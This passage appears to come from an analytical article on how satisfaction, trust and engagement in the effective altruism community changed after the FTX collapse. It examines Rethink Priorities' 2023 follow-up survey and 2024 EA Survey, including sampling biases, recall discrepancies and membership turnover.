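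Some giving has recovered. The Animal Welfare Fund, part of EA Funds, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other funds were in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire people to lead them. Pledges at EA Global and its regional conferences rose by 76%, counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. These pledges are only part of Giving What We Can's total, so they cannot show whether the 70% fall has reversed.

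CEA's leaders now describe the period after FTX much as West's critics did, writing that "downward spirals posed a potentially existential risk to EA's future". They have a reason to stress how bad things were, since a low starting point makes the later growth look more impressive.

CEA worked hard to produce the recovery, so it does not show that the damage from FTX has been repaired. CEA expanded its one-day community summits from three to nine, started an online careers course, advertised EA Global more heavily and held its largest virtual event. It described this as its first concerted effort to grow the community since the collapse. In July 2023 it had considered the flow of newcomers "already at or above healthy levels" and had not tried to increase it. Some of the earlier decline may reflect that choice, along with the loss of FTX's money, the pause in outreach and the end of the publicity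 for MacAskill's book. Participation could have fallen and risen for these reasons even if members' opinion of the movement had stayed the same.

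## The follow-up of late 2023 and the 2024 EA Survey

Rethink Priorities measured satisfaction twice more after the first weeks of the crisis. The Extra EA Survey, a short follow-up, had 398 respondents between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, lower than just after the collapse. In the full EA Survey of December 2024, the average was 7.11. The surveys reached different people, so some of the difference between these averages may come from who answered rather than from changes of mind.

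### How the follow-up reached people

Moss (2023), in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, presented the follow-up as a way to gather timely information before the next full survey. Rethink Priorities emailed people who had agreed in 2022 to receive further surveys, and advertised the follow-up on the EA Forum on 15 December. At most a quarter of the roughly 1,600 people on the mailing list responded. Many may never have seen the invitation, since Moss said the emails often went to spam folders. Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can found one in his.

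Respondents recruited by email were more satisfied than the rest, as the researchers had expected of people who volunteer for extra surveys. The others, mostly from the forum, were more likely to mention most of the reasons for dissatisfaction, particularly FTX and a lack of diversity. The forum post advertised a separate survey on sexual harassment, which may have drawn people with complaints about how the community treats women. Average satisfaction therefore depends partly on how many respondents came from each source. The sample closely resembled that of 2022 in engagement and gender.

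### Falling scores and rising memories

Moss and colleagues compared the 6.77 with an average of 6.99 among people who answered after the collapse in 2022. The fall was 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.05 to 0.41. Among people they could match across both surveys, the fall was 0.41 points, with a wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.86. An interval this wide suggests the matched group had fewer than about 100 people.

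The matched group had also started high, at 7.4. People who are unusually content in one survey tend to be closer to average in the next, so part of the group's larger fall may be regression to the mean.

AnonymousEAForumAccount added the new fall to the earlier one and estimated a total drop of 0.7 to 1.4 points since before the collapse. The upper end is too high, because it appears to add the one-point fall in the 2022 median to the fall in the matched group's average. Adding the falls in the averages gives 0.76 points. The recorded scores alone show a drop of at least 0.5 points, from at least 7.27 before the collapse to 6.77.

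The follow-up also asked people how satisfied they remembered being "shortly after the FTX collapse at the end of 2022". They rated their current satisfaction 0.27 points higher than their remembered satisfaction.

| Group | Recorded after the collapse | Remembered a year later | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 6.99 | about 6.5 | 6.77 |
| Matched respondents | 7.4 | 6.9 | about 7.0 |

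The approximate figures follow from the published differences. The contradiction is clearest among the matched respondents, who had recorded 7.4 but later remembered it as 6.9.

After a year of bad news, respondents may have misremembered being unhappier in December 2022 than they were, in which case their satisfaction had fallen since then without their noticing. Moss and colleagues thought it plausible that respondents were instead remembering a later low point, when they knew more about the scandal. Satisfaction would then have kept falling after December 2022 and partly recovered by the end of 2023. The 2022 data offer some support for this explanation, because the larger decline came some weeks after the collapse.

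The question specified the end of 2022, which counts against the second explanation. But few people can remember exactly which month they felt a certain way, and the scandals of early 2023 came so soon after FTX that respondents may have remembered them as one episode. Rethink Priorities collected no scores in those months that could settle the matter.

The half-point gap between the remembered and recorded ratings is almost as large as the 0.54-point fall that respondents reported from memory in December 2022, though those respondents were looking back only a few weeks.

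Satisfaction seems to have fallen most among highly engaged people during 2023. Moss told a reader that highly engaged people had been more satisfied than moderately engaged people after the collapse, but the two groups were about level a year later.

### Trust, leadership and the wish for change

Most respondents still trusted all three organisations, but trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had declined since December 2022. Trust in 80,000 Hours also appeared to have declined, though the data were compatible with no change. Too few people could be matched across the surveys to track individual changes, so these comparisons use everyone who answered each survey, and any differences between the samples would also affect the results.

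Respondents trusted CEA much less than the other two organisations, by 0.88 standard deviations compared with 80,000 Hours and 0.81 compared with Open Philanthropy. If trust followed a bell curve, the average level of trust in CEA would fall at about the 19th percentile of trust in 80,000 Hours. These differences are much better supported than the changes over time, because the same people rated all three organisations.

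More respondents agreed (41%) than disagreed (22%) that "EA currently has a vacuum of leadership". Moss put little weight on this result, considering the statement somewhat leading. People who are unhappy in general may also agree with any criticism they are shown. Respondents often mentioned leadership when describing their complaints in their own words, but some of these complaints were about unaccountable leaders and too much centralised power, which do not clearly imply a lack of leadership.

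On a separate question, 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had as a result of FTX, and 26% did not. In December 2022, slightly more people had disagreed than agreed that the community should look "very different", but that was a stronger statement, so the two results do not necessarily show a shift in opinion. AnonymousEAForumAccount took the later result as a sign that members were unimpressed by the limited public efforts at transparency and self-examination since the collapse.

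### What people stopped doing

Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they had become less engaged with effective altruism over the past year, 29% said they had become more engaged, and 31% reported no change. Some net decline would be likely even in a healthy community, because the emails went to people who had been involved enough to take the survey a year earlier. Some of them would become less involved in any year, and newcomers were not on the mailing list.

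The follow-up also listed specific things that people might have stopped doing.

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped engaging with online EA spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA | 6% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 6% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4% |
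| Stopped donating to EA projects | 3% |

The last two rows represent about 17 and 10 people. Moss and colleagues warned that the results probably look too favourable, because people who had cut ties with the community were much less likely to answer. AnonymousEAForumAccount was surprised that so many of those who remained had made permanent changes.

Moss found that most of these changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale. But dropping the name was common at every level of satisfaction, and people who did it were somewhat less likely to have made most of the other changes. Moss thought that many of them were still fully committed and had decided that the label was a liability while the press was hostile. Geoffrey Miller, a reader, compared them to cryptocurrency promoters who go quiet when prices are low and start talking again when they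 recover.

That interpretation fits the data well, but such caution has drawbacks for the movement. Moss pointed out that someone who promotes "high impact careers" without naming effective altruism gives up the benefit of an established brand. Newcomers may also take up one project without learning that a wider community exists.

### Reasons for dissatisfaction

All respondents could list reasons for low satisfaction and sort them by importance, regardless of how satisfied they were. Of the 398 respondents, 304 did so. They were on average 1.15 points less satisfied than those who left the question blank.

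Cause prioritisation was the most common "very important" reason (22%), followed by leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%), scandals (18%) and too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism (16%). This last category largely overlapped with cause prioritisation. Most of the other complaints about causes were that animals and global health received too little attention. When reasons of every level of importance were counted, diversity and inclusion was the most common, at 38%.

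Respondents named FTX more often than any other scandal, and 13% gave it as a very important reason. That is about 40 people, or a tenth of everyone who took the survey. By comparison, 4% named the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman and 3% named harassment.

This figure probably understates how much FTX contributed. A complaint that leaders had avoided accountability over Bankman-Fried could count under leadership, and a lost grant could count under funding. The researchers also suspected that respondents remembered recent events more readily, and the OpenAI dispute was only weeks old.

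AnonymousEAForumAccount asked why long-standing complaints about causes and diversity should make people less satisfied than they had been in 2022. Moss suggested that FTX had damaged faith in the movement's leaders, making people more receptive to other criticisms. Moss thought much of the community had previously assumed that its core organisations knew what they were doing. The explanation is plausible, but this survey cannot test it, because nobody had asked the same people for their reasons before the collapse and no single complaint stood out among the least satisfied.

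### Whether the unhappiest had left

AnonymousEAForumAccount thought the satisfaction scores showed that unhappy people were more likely to avoid the survey than to take it in order to complain. Compared with late 2022, fewer people gave scores of 9 or 10 and more gave scores from 3 to 5. But the share who gave a 2 had hardly changed, and almost nobody gave a 1. If satisfaction was falling, the lowest scores should have become more common too, unless the people who would have given them were no longer taking the survey. As a rough correction, the critic proposed assuming that scores of 1 and 2 had really grown as much as scores of 3 to 5.

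Moss replied that the sample was too small to support this. Very few people had ever given the lowest scores, so the estimate for each of those scores was uncertain. A simple calculation supports Moss's point. If 1% of the community would give a score of 1, a random sample of 398 people would contain about four such people on average, but about one sample in eleven would contain one or none.

The critic accepted that the bias could not be measured but still thought it the simplest explanation. The bias is likely regardless of what the lowest scores show, and a small number of missing people could greatly affect the average. If people who would have given a 2 made up 5% of the community and none of them answered, the true average would be about 6.53 instead of 6.77, which would double the fall since December 2022.

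### The 2024 EA Survey

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) announced the next full survey, which opened on 9 December 2024 and was due to close on 31 December. It had 42% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey, which was open for two months. The shorter period may explain part of the drop, but a smaller or less interested community would also produce fewer responses.

According to the EA Forum's index *Surveys*, the demographic results appeared on 28 February 2025. The satisfaction results came out after the first three reports in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*. The satisfaction results do not cover trust in the three organisations, so the late 2023 follow-up remains the latest published measure of that trust in this series.

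Satisfaction averaged 7.11, and about 47% of respondents gave a score of 8 or higher, compared with fewer than 40% in the follow-up. Highly engaged people were again more satisfied than the less engaged, by half a point. Just over half of respondents were comfortable telling others about their involvement, and 70% would be comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces. Rethink Priorities had not asked these two questions before, so the answers do not show whether people had become less reluctant to use the movement's name.

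The report gives the 95% confidence interval for the average of 7.11 as 7.03 to 7.34, which is almost certainly a misprint. An interval for an average should extend about equally far in both directions, and 7.34 is also the upper limit printed for 2020. The correct upper limit is probably 7.19.

Most respondents (85.9%) thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years. The figure in *EA Survey 2022* was 84.1%, and chance could account for the difference. The published coding looks wrong, because the answers ran from 1 ("impossible") to 7 ("certain"), but the report counts 3 as even odds and 4 to 6 as likely. Nobody chose "impossible", so the researchers probably renumbered the other six answers from 1 to 6 before grouping them, in which case the percentages would be correct.

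The published averages of about 5.5 must still be based on the original numbers, because an average that high on the shorter scale would require nearly everyone in the "likely" group to be certain of staying.

Some readers of the December 2022 results had feared that the movement would become more male and more longtermist. The share of men rose from 66.2% to 68.8%, but was still below the 70.5% of 2020. People's expectations of staying in the movement no longer varied much with their views on causes, and hardly varied at all with their views on AI risk. Ballan reported in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that support for work on AI risk had grown steadily, but so had support for animal welfare, which critics of longtermism would mostly welcome.

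### Comparing the survey years

Rethink Priorities described satisfaction as slightly but not significantly lower than in 2020. This does not rule out an effect from FTX. The 2022 average of 7.16 makes the decline look small and gradual because it combines answers from before and after the collapse. Separating them shows a sharper fall and a partial recovery.

| Survey | Average satisfaction | Who answered |
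|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 | Open to all |
| 2022, before the collapse | at least 7.27 | Open to all; more of the highly engaged |
| 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 | Open to all; fewer of the highly engaged |
| Late 2023 | 6.77 | Mostly earlier respondents, by email |
| 2024 | 7.11 | Open to all |

Moss and colleagues give 6.99 for the third row, which is too close to the table's figure to affect the pattern. On the recorded scores, satisfaction in 2024 had regained at most half of what it lost in late 2022.

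The claim that the decline since 2020 was not significant is also doubtful. With the misprint corrected, the published figures imply a difference of 0.15 points and a standard error of about 0.06. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 times, so researchers would normally call the decline significant. Neither the change from 2020 to 2022 nor the change from 2022 to 2024 is significant by itself, and that may be what Rethink Priorities meant.

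Changes in membership can also make averages recover without anyone becoming happier. In 2024, people who joined that year averaged 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25. Suppose a scandal lowers the average in a community of 1,000 people from 7.30 to 6.90. Then 300 people leave, 300 newcomers with an average of 7.55 arrive, and nobody who stays changes their score.

| Stage | If leavers are typical (6.90) | If leavers are unhappier (6.00) |
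|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 7.30 | 7.30 |
| After the scandal | 6.90 | 6.90 |
| After 300 people leave | 6.90 | 7.29 |
| After 300 newcomers arrive | 7.10 | 7.37 |

Half the loss disappears in the first case and all of it in the second. The real effect could be smaller or even reversed, because the 2024 sample was older than the 2022 sample and had fewer students, so it may have had fewer newcomers. Turnover is a stronger explanation for the rise from 6.77 to 7.11, because the follow-up went mainly to people already involved in 2022.

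The people answering the survey changed between 2022 and 2024. Rethink Priorities could identify about 3,200 of the 2022 respondents by their email addresses or accounts, but could not match roughly three-quarters of them to a 2024 response. Some had left the movement, while others had skipped the survey or used a different address.

The left-wing share of respondents fell, seemingly more because people changed their views than because they left. One reader had suspected that left-wing members quit over the scandals. Moss found that 77% of earlier left-wing respondents did not take the 2024 survey, compared with 73% of those on the centre left and 74% of centrists. Of the left-wing respondents who returned, 27% now placed themselves on the centre left. The published results do not include the same comparison for satisfaction, which would show whether it had recovered among people who lived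 through the collapse.

### Surveys since 2024

In early 2025 Moss said that Rethink Priorities planned another interim survey later that year and a full one in 2026. Neither appears to have come out. Rethink Priorities did not mention either survey in its November 2025 account of the survey team's work and funding needs, and a reader of Ballan's digest of the 2024 results asked why there had been no 2025 survey. Responses to any survey in late 2026 would also reflect that year's attacks on effective altruism by Trump administration officials, which Forlini (2026) described in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.
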